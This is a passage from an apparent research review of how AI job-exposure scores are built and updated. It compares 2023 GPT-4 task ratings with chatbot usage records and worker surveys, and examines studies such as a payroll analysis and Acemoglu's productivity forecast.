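OpenAI's measure has the same ceiling, based on the 2023 labels, but counts use differently. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorts 921 American occupations into four groups by how much of the work AI could do, whether a person must still be involved, and whether lower prices would raise demand for what the occupation produces. GPT-5.4 rated human involvement and demand. Tasks that need added software count in full toward the ceiling.

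To measure actual use, Richmond matched work-related ChatGPT conversations from the second half of 2025 to O\*NET tasks. These came from consumer accounts. If $u_i$ is now a task's share of those conversations, and $e_i$ is the share one would expect from the working time Americans spend on it, an occupation's realised exposure is

$$R = \sum_i w_i\, f_i\, \min\left(1, \frac{u_i}{e_i}\right)$$

A task that accounts for 1% of working time and 0.5% of conversations counts as half realised. If everyone then uses ChatGPT twice as much for every task, the task's share of conversations is still 0.5%, so its score does not change. A surge in use for one popular task can lower the scores of others by shrinking their share of conversations. Richmond plans to compare future releases with the level of the first one, so that they show growth. The first release, however, shows how use is distributed across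 tasks, and readers could easily mistake its percentages for the share of working time in which people use AI.

| Group | Share of jobs | Realised exposure | 2023 ceiling | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 23.8% | 90.0% | 66.2 |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 14.9% | 67.1% | 52.3 |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 22.7% | 72.4% | 49.7 |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 6.4% | 27.4% | 21.0 |

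### What an old ceiling does to the gap

Both companies report a large gap between what AI can do and what people use it for, which OpenAI calls the "capability overhang". Each company subtracts use in 2025 from feasibility as raters judged it in 2023, so its estimate of the gap can be wrong even if the usage records are perfect.

Suppose the 2023 labels rated 40% of an occupation's work as feasible for AI. By 2026, AI can help with 60% of the work, and workers use it for 20%, including 8 points for tasks that became feasible after 2023. A measure that still counts only the tasks labeled feasible in 2023 would record 12 points of use and report a gap of 28 points, when the true gap is 40. If use keeps growing, the reported gap could close while workers still don't use AI for many of the tasks it could help with.

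An old ceiling can also make the gap look too large. Some of the original 40 points may have depended on software that raters could easily imagine but nobody built. If 10 points did, and AI had gained no other abilities, the true ceiling would be 30% and the gap only 18 points. Both errors probably occur, in different occupations. Researchers cannot tell from the records when the ceiling is too low, because the filter keeps recorded use from exceeding it.

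For the jobs that Richmond places at high automation risk, the ceiling can rise by at most 10 points. An outdated ceiling matters much more for the group with less immediate change, where the 2023 labels rule out 72.6% of working time. This group contains nearly half of all jobs. The first question in sorting occupations is whether people could use AI extensively in them. If the answer depends on the 2023 labels, some jobs may be in this group only because nobody has rated their tasks again.

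### Microsoft's Copilot scores

Microsoft's measure avoids this problem by starting from what people did with the product. *Working with AI* (2025) identifies work activities in conversations with Bing Copilot, now called Microsoft Copilot. It distinguishes the work the user wants help with from what the AI does. If a caretaker asks how to fix a boiler, the user's goal is to repair equipment, and the AI's part is to explain a procedure. A score based on goals would give Copilot some credit for repair work it didn't do, while one based on the AI's part would give it credit for teaching.

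However, Yin and Ogut describe the Copilot score as based on roughly 200,000 conversations from September 2024, before most people had used reasoning models or agents. Bick and colleagues report that no newer version had appeared by August 2026. The score therefore has no ceiling from 2023, but its capability baseline is what Copilot could do in 2024.

### Different users, different scores

Yin and Ogut tested how much these scores depend on who uses each product. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, and 52% of those that businesses generate through its programming interface. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of consumer conversations. Yin and Ogut measure this imbalance with the ratio

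$$\psi_o = \frac{\text{occupation's share of conversations}}{\text{occupation's share of employment}}$$

which is about 9 for computing and 0.08 for food preparation.

One study rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's measure with conversations from different sources and compared it with other scores based on Claude and Copilot use. It then used each measure to compare changes in employment after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations. The data were the same each time: 13.1 million survey records of American workers from 2015 to 2024. The largest estimated effect was 1.9 times the smallest. Replacing Claude's consumer conversations with business ones turned the estimate from negative to positive, though the positive estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

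Yin and Ogut attribute that reversal to the users, because both sets of conversations involved the same models and classifier. But some business traffic comes from programs that process documents automatically, so the two channels differ in how the models are used as well as in who uses them. The reversal is still a problem for anyone who wants one score per occupation.

They also divided the scores by $\psi_o$, so that each occupation counted according to its share of the workforce. The table shows how this changed the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, in percentage points.

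| Estimate | Original | Reweighted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, rebuilt Anthropic measure | −0.139 | −0.010 | 93% |
| Employment, Copilot | −0.191 | −0.110 | 42% |
| Official ten-year job growth projections, Anthropic measure | −0.70 | −0.38 | 45% |

In support of their measure, Massenkoff and McCrory cited the finding that government forecasters expect slower growth in occupations with higher observed exposure (third row). When Yin and Ogut instead used a survey of workers' own AI use, the relationship reversed, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the survey measure went with projected growth 1.67 points higher.

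These tests show convincingly that the choice of platform affects the results, but the reweighted figures are not necessarily closer to the truth. Programmers are overrepresented in Claude's records partly because AI is unusually useful to them, and dividing by $\psi_o$ removes that real difference along with the bias. Yin and Ogut found that occupations with high ratios also tend to report more AI use in the survey, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.39. They also note that if a score consists only of conversation shares, the correction reduces it to employment shares. After reweighting, cashiers rank among the most exposed occupations, possibly more because there are so many of them than because of what AI can do for them. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a plausible range, which relies on the untested assumption that the bias in which tasks people bring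 to the platform runs in the same direction as the bias in which occupations use it.

In Yin and Ogut's comparison of Anthropic's releases, the overall ranking of occupations was fairly stable between December 2024 and February 2026, with a correlation of 0.85, though 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute the movement to changes in the user base, since Anthropic launched Claude Code and changed its prices in those months. But Claude also improved greatly, from version 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, so some of the movement may be capability drift, which cannot be separated from changes in the user base using the conversation records alone.

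### Asking workers directly

A survey also reaches people who do not use the platform, including those who do not use AI at all. Bick and colleagues questioned about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, and weighted the answers to match the population. They showed each worker the ten most important O\*NET activities for their occupation. Workers marked which ones they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who use AI for it.

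By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it, but in only about 40% of occupations did at least half use it. Fewer than 3% of tasks had adoption rates above 50%. The highest rate was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

The survey can also be used to check the 2023 scores against later behaviour. Alpha, which covers only what a chatbot could do alone, explained 4.5% of the variation in adoption between occupations, while beta explained 40% and zeta 50%. Alpha, the part that described AI in early 2023, was therefore a poor guide to AI use in 2025 and 2026. The scores that included the raters' guesses about future software did better, which suggests that many of those guesses were sound. However, Felten, Raj and Seamans's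 index, which predates ChatGPT, did slightly better still, at 53%. All of these scores may track adoption mainly because office workers use AI more than manual workers do.

Zeta implied that 54% of receptionists would use AI, but only 7.6% said they did. For construction equipment operators, Zeta implied 19.5%, but 60.7% said they used AI. Not every gap this large is reliable, because the researchers included occupations with as few as 20 respondents. In a sample that small, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

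Bick and colleagues compared the survey with the companies' conversation records. Across 332 work activities, the correlation with the survey's distribution of AI use was 0.34 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.10 for Microsoft. Correlations between the companies' records were also low, from 0.08 to 0.38. Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how conversations are classified. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages fell under "Edit written materials or documents", an activity that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as writing a legal brief. Similarly, O\*NET would count an economics professor's data analysis as researching a topic, but a classifier without the professor's job title may assign a request for help with it to data analysis, which O\*NET lists for other occupations.

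A task's share of conversations would be hard to interpret even with perfect classification. In Bick and colleagues' model it is

$$c_t = \frac{\omega_t\, a_t\, n_t}{C}$$

where $\omega_t$ is the task's share of all work, $a_t$ is the adoption rate, $n_t$ is the number of chats it takes to help with the task once, and $C$ is the total number of chats. If two tasks have the same adoption rate, but one is twice as common and takes three times as many chats, its share is six times as large. Researchers who calibrate exposure ratings to records of Claude use, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* does, bring these distortions into their ratings.

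The survey misses tasks outside the ten it lists for each occupation, and people may not notice AI that works inside other software, such as automatic writing suggestions. For that reason, Bick and colleagues consider their overall adoption figures a lower bound. But the answers are self-reported, and someone who regularly uses AI for a task may save only a few minutes.

### Use as a lower bound on capability

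Repeated use of AI for a task shows that people find it worth trying, which is useful evidence of what AI can do. It does not show that AI halves the time needed at equal quality, which the 2023 rubric requires. In January 2026, Anthropic addressed part of this problem with another job measure, which weighted the tasks in its records by how often Claude succeeded at them. Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. If success is checked this way and tasks are classified correctly, recorded use can set a lower bound on exposure.

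A lack of recorded use is much weaker evidence about what AI can do than recorded use is. Massenkoff and McCrory found no record of Claude authorising drug refills, although they agree with the 2023 label that a language model could speed up the task. Law, privacy rules or an employer's software may prevent people from using AI for it. Bick and colleagues suggest that receptionists and medical secretaries face similar barriers and have weaker incentives to try AI.

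Whether a worker uses AI for a given task depends at least as much on the worker's habits as on the task. Bick and colleagues found that differences between tasks account for only about 11% of the variation in use. Including consistent differences between individuals raised the share to 44%. People who had used AI for at least six months applied it to more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. A rising adoption rate may therefore mean that workers are learning to use the AI they already have.

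In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, respondents generally thought AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggested. This fits the idea that observed exposure is a lower bound on what AI can do, but all the respondents already used Claude, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations.

Measures of use are also least informative where AI replaces people entirely. If an insurer has software process all its routine claims, the clerks who used to process them no longer report using AI for that task. Bick and colleagues' adoption rate would then describe only the clerks who still process claims at other firms, and it could fall even as AI took over more of the work.

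## Do conclusions drawn from the 2023 scores still hold?

A study that relied on an outdated exposure score may still have reached the right conclusion. If the conclusion depends only on translators being more exposed than roofers, a ranking from 2023 could remain usable for many years. A productivity forecast depends on how much work is exposed, and that figure can be wrong even if the ranking is correct.

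### Who reused the scores

Lund and colleagues mapped a sample of studies from 2024 to 2026 that build on the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. Universities, research organisations, AI companies and government bodies produced these studies and used the scores for very different purposes.

Humlum and Vestergaard used the scores to choose which occupations to follow in a later study of chatbots in Danish workplaces. They could include only occupations that matched cleanly between the American and international classifications. Pedro Serôdio used the scores as one of four exposure measures in an analysis of British employment, wages and hours. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey made beta their main measure in a study of hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries, and found that postings fell by 6.1% in highly exposed occupations.

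Sam Manning and colleagues looked for groups of workers with high exposure and little capacity to adapt, which depends on such things as savings, age and transferable skills. If an occupation's 2023 exposure score is now too low, this method would miss its workers, even if they would struggle to find other work.

Some reuse is indirect. The map includes a 2026 study of career paths that cites only Manning and colleagues and Massenkoff and McCrory, who had both used the 2023 scores, and not the original study.

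In June 2026, Lund and colleagues complained that policy studies kept using the 2023 scores while newer measures circulated mainly among researchers. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, from November of that year, still uses GPT-4's beta ratings as its main measure. But reusing the old scores is a problem only if a study needs something they can no longer provide.

### Rank, level and change

| What the study needs | Typical use | When the 2023 scores fail |
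|---|---|---|
| Rank | Comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones | When occupations change places |
| Level | Estimating how much work AI could affect | When scores should be higher or lower, even by the same amount everywhere |
| Change | Asking whether jobs disappeared where exposure grew fastest | Always, because the scores describe only one date |

To measure changes in exposure, Dominski and Lee had language models rate five stages of AI, then compared the scores with US employment data from 2022–23 and 2024–25. According to Lund and colleagues, a 10-point rise in an occupation's exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. That result depends on the accuracy of the models' guesses about each stage, but nobody could have attempted the analysis with the 2023 scores alone.

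Most studies of employment use a regression, which in its simplest form fits a straight line to occupations' exposure scores and changes in employment. Suppose four occupations scored 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in 2023, and employment then fell by 2% for every 0.1 of exposure to current AI. A researcher with only the 2023 scores would get the following results.

| Change in exposure since 2023 | Current exposure | Change in employment | Estimated effect per 0.1 of the old score |
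|---|---|---|---|
| Rose by 0.2 everywhere | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | −6%, −10%, −14%, −18% | −2% |
| Rose most where it was already high | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 | −2%, −8%, −14%, −20% | −3% |
| Rose most where it was low | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | −8%, −10%, −12%, −14% | −1% |
| Rose so unevenly that the order changed | 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 | −14%, −16%, −12%, −14% | +0.2% |

An equal rise in every score doesn't affect the estimate, because it moves every point sideways by the same distance and doesn't change the slope of the line. In the second and third rows, the occupations keep their order, but the estimate is wrong by half. In the last row, the researcher would conclude that exposure slightly increased employment, although it reduced employment in all four occupations.

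In general, if $X$ is the old score, $D$ is the change in exposure since then, and $b$ is the true effect of current exposure, the estimated effect is

$$\hat b = b\left(1 + \frac{\operatorname{cov}(X, D)}{\operatorname{var}(X)}\right)$$

as long as nothing else that affects employment is related to the old score. The covariance, $\operatorname{cov}(X, D)$, is positive if exposure rose most in occupations that already scored high, negative if it rose most in those that scored low, and zero if it rose equally everywhere.

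Many researchers standardise the scores, which means measuring each occupation's distance from the average in standard deviations. Standardising removes the error in the second and third rows, where the scores only spread out or moved closer together by a constant factor. It cannot correct the error in the last row. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* standardises the scores but warns that this doesn't make two measures cover the same technology.

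Purely random errors usually only pull an estimated effect towards zero, but uneven drift can exaggerate or reverse it. So can the errors that Yin and colleagues found between raters and that Yin and Ogut found between platforms.

The differences between the old and newer scores are related to pay. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, the grounded scores lower average exposure from 0.177 to 0.127 for the lowest-paid fifth of American workers, but only from 0.498 to 0.493 for the highest-paid fifth. Part of this pattern comes from the new rubric and raters rather than from drift. Still, an error related to pay is easy to confuse with anything else that affected high-paid and low-paid workers differently after 2022, such as higher interest rates or remote work.

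### How well has the ranking held?

Occupations rank in much the same order on the 2023 scores as on the adjusted 2026 scores in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, provided that added software gets some credit. The rank correlation is 0.92 at the usual half credit (beta), 0.86 at quarter credit and 0.54 at no credit (alpha). The 2023 scores are therefore still defensible in studies that use beta, which include most of those discussed here, but not in studies that use alpha.

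Many occupations can change rank even when the correlation between two sets of scores is 0.92. If both sets followed a bell curve, about a fifth of the occupations in the top fifth would drop out of that group. About half would drop out if the correlation were 0.54.

Single occupations moved much further than the correlation suggests.

| Occupation | 2023 score | 2026 score, adjusted to Claude use |
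|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |

An adviser telling a court reporter and a paralegal which of them was more exposed would have given opposite answers using the 2023 and 2026 scores. AI did not become worse at court reporting between those years, but the 2026 raters gave much lower scores to work that depends on physical presence or real-time interaction, and they may have gone too far.

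The agreement is also not quite independent evidence, because the Claude records used for the adjustment were filtered by the 2023 labels. This probably explains little of the agreement, since the adjustment only sets the weight given to each of seven models. Rai's finding raises a more serious doubt, because two scores that mainly reflect mental work would agree however much AI's abilities had changed in between.

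### The payroll study

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and adjusted for events that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations remained stable.

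The study's main exposure measure is GPT-4's beta ratings from 2023. The economists divide occupations into five groups by score and compare how employment changed in each, so they need only a roughly correct ranking. The comparison is the same whether the top group's average exposure is 0.6 or 0.8, provided the right occupations are in it.

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and reported a gap of 19%. Since November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81, or 19% below 1. By the same method, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in under a year. The 19% figure is not comparable with the 16% figure because it comes from a simpler calculation.

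Using a different exposure score barely changes the result. With each of five alternatives, including Felten, Raj and Seamans's index and the Copilot scores, employment of young workers fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed group and grew in the least exposed ones. The economists also used records of Claude use, which distinguish automating a task from assisting a person. A one-standard-deviation increase in the automation measure was associated with about 10% lower employment of young workers in the March 2025 release, and about 8% lower when they combined three later releases.

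This is strong evidence that the gap does not depend on quirks in GPT-4's ratings. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the gap. Most of these measures separate office work from manual work in much the same way, so something else that hurt young office workers after 2022 would produce a similar gap with every score.

Old scores could even make the gap look too small. Suppose a quarter of the workers in the "less exposed" groups were in occupations that AI had become able to help with since 2023, and their employment also fell by 11%. For the less exposed groups as a whole to have grown by 10%, employment among the other three quarters must have grown by 17%. The exposed workers would then be 24% below the truly unexposed ones, instead of 19%. The shares in this example are invented, but it shows that new scores wouldn't necessarily shrink a gap found with old ones.

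The study's other tests give more reason to doubt its conclusions than the age of its scores does. The table shows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Test | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| No controls | −17.9 points |
| Controlling for exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Controlling for remote work | −15.2 points |
| Controlling for the share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |

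Controlling for education halves the gap, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the control could remove some of AI's real effect. They reason that language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, so education may be part of how AI affects work. They treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range.

They also changed their account of what happened before ChatGPT. In 2025 they wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment in earlier years. The revision reports that the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, but the other 17 took the exposed occupations below their relative position in 2018–19, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

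Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The survey gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration.

One result did change after the researchers improved how they matched exposure scores to ADP's occupation codes, filled in missing codes and added newer data. Comparing workers within the same firm, they had originally estimated a fall of 11.7 log points (roughly 11%) for the most exposed fifth. With the same method and the revised data, the estimate was 5.3 log points and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth held up, at 12.8 log points. Because the researchers made all three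 changes at once, it is unclear how much the matching mattered, but matching errors, like old scores, can put an occupation in the wrong group.

Other economists have reached different conclusions with similar methods. According to a Brookings review, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations than in others. They got broadly the same result with several exposure measures. Their survey sample was too small to examine narrow age groups in detail, so they may have missed the pattern among young workers. New exposure scores would not resolve this disagreement. The review describes the evidence on AI's current effects as inconclusive.

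### Acemoglu's productivity forecast

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) used exposure estimates to forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He concluded that the gain would be at most 0.66% over ten years. This result depends on the level of exposure, so it would change even if every occupation's score rose by the same amount.

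It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics which implies that the gain equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu took about 19.9% of tasks as exposed, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. A gain of 0.66% then implies an average cost saving of about 14.4%:

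$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

The 14.4% is lower than the labour saving because firms also pay for equipment and buildings. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares forecasts, reports speed-ups of 1.2 to 1.6 times in the experiments behind Acemoglu's figure, which means saving between 17% and 38% of a worker's time. The middle of that range is about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so a 27% labour saving cuts total costs by about 14.4%.

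Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same framework but estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed, about twice Acemoglu's share. Putting 40% into his calculation doubles the gain to 1.3%. Both forecasts draw on the 2023 scores, so the difference reflects how they count exposed work rather than better AI. Penn Wharton counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

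Newer ratings don't clearly raise the forecast either. The average score in *Who Counts as Exposed?* was about a tenth below or a third above the 2023 average, depending on whether the raters received supporting evidence. If Acemoglu's exposed share had changed in the same proportion, his forecast would be between 0.59% and 0.88%.

The table shows the effect of changing other inputs. The 50% profitable share is an illustrative assumption, and a 48% cost saving corresponds to AI saving 90% of a worker's time.

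| Tasks exposed | Profitable share of those | Cost saving | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| 40% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 23% | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| 19.9% | 50% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| 19.9% | 23% | 48% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 50% | 48% | 9.6% |

With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, the forecast would reach only 3.3% even if every task in the economy were exposed. The outdated exposure share therefore matters less than the other two numbers, which are also old. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, software that interprets images, and it depends on what AI costs compared with wages. The cost saving comes from experiments in 2022 and 2023 that used much weaker models than today's.

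According to *AI Economics*, Anthropic's January 2026 estimate covers nearly the same share of wages as Acemoglu's, about 18–20%. But Anthropic's analysts use speed-ups of 9 to 12 times, taken from conversations with Claude in late 2025, and leave out the profitability test, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. They estimate that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after adjusting for tasks where Claude fails and for new bottlenecks elsewhere. Even with those adjustments, AI could raise productivity more in one year than Acemoglu expected in ten.

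The larger estimate probably overstates the average speed-up on exposed tasks, because people choose to bring Claude the tasks it is good at. The experiments, by contrast, assigned AI to workers whether or not they would have chosen it. Claude could make a few well-suited tasks ten times faster even if the average speed-up across everything that raters labelled as exposed were much smaller. Economists updating Acemoglu's forecast would need new experiments on time savings and new cost estimates, as well as new exposure scores. If they replaced only the scores, they would be combining the range of tasks that AI can help with in 2026 with the time that chatbots saved in 2023.

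## How can an estimate be built so that it can be updated?

Economists still use the 2023 scores partly because nobody designed them to be repeated. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, which describes an index built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that if an index is expensive to recompute, people treat it as fixed, whatever its makers intend. Its makers can avoid this by planning the second release before they publish the first.

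### Seven steps

1. Name the AI system that raters should assume, with its version and date. The MIT instructions describe the system's tools in detail, including a web browser and office software, but identify the model only as the most capable available in 2026. The best models improved considerably during that year, so two raters could follow the instructions and picture quite different systems.
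2. Fix the test of exposure, including the time saving, the required quality and the software that workers already have. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* requires a 25% saving beyond existing productivity tools, so its results could change if those tools improved. Changing the threshold also matters, as Henseke and colleagues found. Anyone who wants a better test should run it alongside the old one for at least one release.
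3. Keep every rater's label for every task, with the evidence and reasoning behind it. A task score of 0.5 could mean that all the raters chose E2, or that half chose E0 and half chose E1. The MIT researchers stored their labels, so they could recalculate their results for five integration credits without running the models again.
4. Give version numbers to the task list, time weights and employment counts, and show the effect of changing each one. Suppose an occupation's twenty equally weighted tasks average 0.40, and O\*NET's staff add two tasks that score 1. The average rises to 0.45 although AI has not changed. A second average, for only the tasks on both lists, would reveal this. Employment can have a similar effect. In Britain, exposure has risen since 2017 mainly because of shifts between occupations, according to *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*
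5. Report results for several raters and several integration credits. Readers who see only one of each can't tell whether another reasonable choice would turn a rise into a fall.
6. Re-rate on a schedule announced in advance. Otherwise, the makers might update the index only when they expect an interesting result.
7. Publish the changes task by task, with a reason for each.

The last step matters because averages hide most changes. When the MIT researchers compared GPT-4's 2023 labels with their own grounded labels, adjusted to Claude use, 6,328 of 18,203 labels (35%) had changed, although the two sets rank occupations in nearly the same order.

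Those changes have different causes. For lawyers, preparing legal briefs moved from E2 to E1, which could reflect better AI. For flight attendants, announcing delays moved from E1 to E0, which must be due to the new raters or their instructions, not AI. Maintaining a licence moved from E0 to E1. The researchers consider this an apparent error because the slow part is the issuing authority's process, not the paperwork. If each change came with a reason, users could decide which changes to accept.

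### How the MIT index handles updates

The MIT index has an automatic update procedure. At each new release, a program adds only new documents to the collection of news articles and research abstracts, then searches the whole collection again for passages relevant to each task. The models rate a task again only if its passages have changed; otherwise the task keeps its old labels. The program then recalculates the weights that adjust the scores to Claude use and saves the result as a new dated release. It keeps earlier releases so that users can compare any two task by task.

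A university laboratory can afford to do this regularly, because each model fits on a single specialised graphics processor. Seven models rating 18,796 tasks once produce 131,572 outputs. The researchers did this twice for the first release, with and without the evidence, which produced about 263,000 outputs. A later update of the version with evidence needs at most half that number, or about 33,000 if a quarter of the tasks have new passages.

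The procedure can miss progress that nobody reports, because a task's label stays the same unless its passages change. New passages that contain no real news can also trigger a fresh rating, and the label might then change by chance. In the earlier test by Mouchel and colleagues, fewer than 1.6% of the grounded labels changed by chance, but across all the tasks that could still mean up to 300 changes. The researchers could measure how often this happens by also re-rating a sample of tasks whose evidence had not changed.

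Recalculating the weights may change the adjusted scores even if no label changes. The adjustment to Claude use gives about half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings. When the researchers repeated the calculation with different numbers of tasks that had recorded Claude use, that model's weight ranged from 0.63 with 388 such tasks to 0.50 with 1,159. If people start using Claude for more tasks, the model's weight may therefore fall and the adjusted scores may rise. The version that weights all seven models equally avoids this, so it is better for measuring change.

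### Linking one release to the next

Statisticians who track consumer prices have a similar problem when they change the basket of goods. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, a chapter of guidance for statistical offices, recommends new weights at least every five years. It tells offices to price the new basket alongside the old one for a year. Suppose the old index averages 120 in that year and the office sets the new one at 100. The linking factor is 1.2, so if the new index later reaches 105, the continued series stands at 126. The difference between 120 and 100 comes from the change of basket, and the link keeps it out of measured inflation.

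Exposure researchers can create an overlap by having the new rater judge the old evidence, meaning the old description of AI and the documents that went with it. In an invented example, the average scores are:

| | 2023 evidence | 2026 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old rater | 0.35 | not run |
| New rater | 0.42 | 0.50 |

As with the purchasing clerk's score, the overlap splits the total rise of 0.15 in two:

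$$\text{change of rater} = 0.42 - 0.35 = 0.07$$
$$\text{capability} = 0.50 - 0.42 = 0.08$$

The researchers could then restate the 2023 figure as 0.42, or continue the old series at 0.43. Using a ratio, as is done for prices, would continue the old series at 0.42 instead (0.50 × 0.35/0.42). Neither method is clearly right for scores that cannot exceed 1, so publishing the restated labels for each task is safer than applying one correction to the average.

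If the old rater still works, it should rate the new evidence too. Suppose it gives 0.41. By its standards, gains in AI capability account for only 0.06 of the increase, and the change of rater accounts for the other 0.09. The raters disagree about how much AI has improved, so reporting a range of 0.06 to 0.08 would be more honest than reporting either figure alone.

The main weakness of this method is hindsight. A price collector can see both baskets on the shelves, but a 2026 model has to judge the AI of 2023 after training on text about later systems. This makes progress look smaller than it was. If the new rater would have given the old evidence 0.38 without that later knowledge, instead of 0.42, the true gain in capability would be 0.12 rather than the 0.08 the overlap suggests. The MIT instructions would make the problem worse in a link, because raters following them must rely entirely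 on their own reasoning when the passages aren't relevant. That is sensible for rating current AI, but it lets later knowledge into a rating of old AI.

Researchers could test for hindsight with tasks that people tried on the old system at the time. If the new rater rates the old system as able to do tasks it failed, the other ratings of that system are probably too high as well. Linking each release to the one before would also help, because the rating model would have to ignore only one year of later progress rather than three. But errors in the links can add up. If each link is off by 0.02 in the same direction, the series is off by 0.08 after four releases, as much as the whole capability gain in the example.

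Researchers may no longer be able to link new estimates cleanly to those from 2023, because the MIT news collection starts in January 2025 and GPT-4 rated the tasks in 2023 without any supporting documents. They could gather articles from 2023, but they would still be comparing a rater that had evidence with one that did not. Open-weight models make it easier to link later estimates, because anyone can keep a copy of the model and rerun it years later.

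O\*NET's advisers have written a procedure for replacing a rating model in another part of the database. Putka, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings*, had three language models rate how much each of 21 personality tendencies, such as attention to detail, helps people perform well in 891 occupations. If one of the models is withdrawn, its replacement must first rate 125 occupations that human experts have already rated, using the same archived O\*NET descriptions. Staff then compare its ratings with the experts' and readjust the scale before rating current occupations. Liu, Putka and colleagues (2026), in *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Basic Interest Ratings*, also used a smaller set of expert ratings to align models' ratings of which activities people in each occupation are likely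 to enjoy.

The method suits personality better than AI exposure. Accountants will probably need attention to detail for many years, so the experts' ratings can serve as a standard for a long time. Expert labels for AI exposure describe one AI system, so a future model can match them only if its ratings disregard later systems. The procedure for checking updates is easier to apply to exposure. An expert reviews every rating that changes by at least one point on the seven-point scale, every rating on which the models differ widely, and all new occupations. In the first round, review changed only 249 of 18,711 ratings, or 1.3%. A similar rule for exposure would have a person review every change from E0 to E1. The MIT comparison had only 13 of these, including the licence error.

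### When should an update happen?

Updating an estimate on a fixed schedule is the simplest option, and it lets users plan. But AI does not improve at a fixed rate, so an interval that suits one period may be too long for the next. Updating after every major model release would follow the technology more closely, but companies release models every few weeks, and many are only slightly better than the last.

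Tying updates to a capability index is a compromise. Suppose researchers had decided in March 2023 to re-rate task exposure whenever the best model scored ten points above their last baseline on Epoch AI's index. The scores given earlier imply updates no later than September 2024, August 2025, June 2026 and November 2026. The first gap would have been 18 months and the last only five. But a ten-point gain might come mostly from mathematics and programming and change few labels for other work.

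Testing a fixed set of tasks is more direct. The makers could choose 200 digital tasks with a mix of labels. The set needs plenty of tasks labelled E0 and E2, since only those labels can rise. Experts would do the tasks once, and the makers would give the same tasks to each important new model. If more than 5% of the labels were wrong, they would re-rate the whole list. With 200 tasks, a measured error rate of 5% has a margin of about three percentage points either way, which is precise enough to trigger an update but not to estimate how much exposure has changed.

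These triggers work best together. The estimate would be released at least once a year, and a large gain on the capability index would prompt a round of testing, which could bring the next release forward. Changes to the task list can follow their own timetable, since only new or reworded tasks need rating. These changes may become more common because O\*NET's staff plan to put more effort into identifying emerging tasks.

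### Who could run it?

The MIT researchers have shown that a university team can build such an index with open-weight models. Whether they will still be updating it in five years depends on their funding and interests. A new release also won't affect tools that use older scores until someone replaces their data. For example, an online map of AI exposure from the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, which uses the same laboratory's methods, takes its measure of theoretical capability from the 2023 scores.

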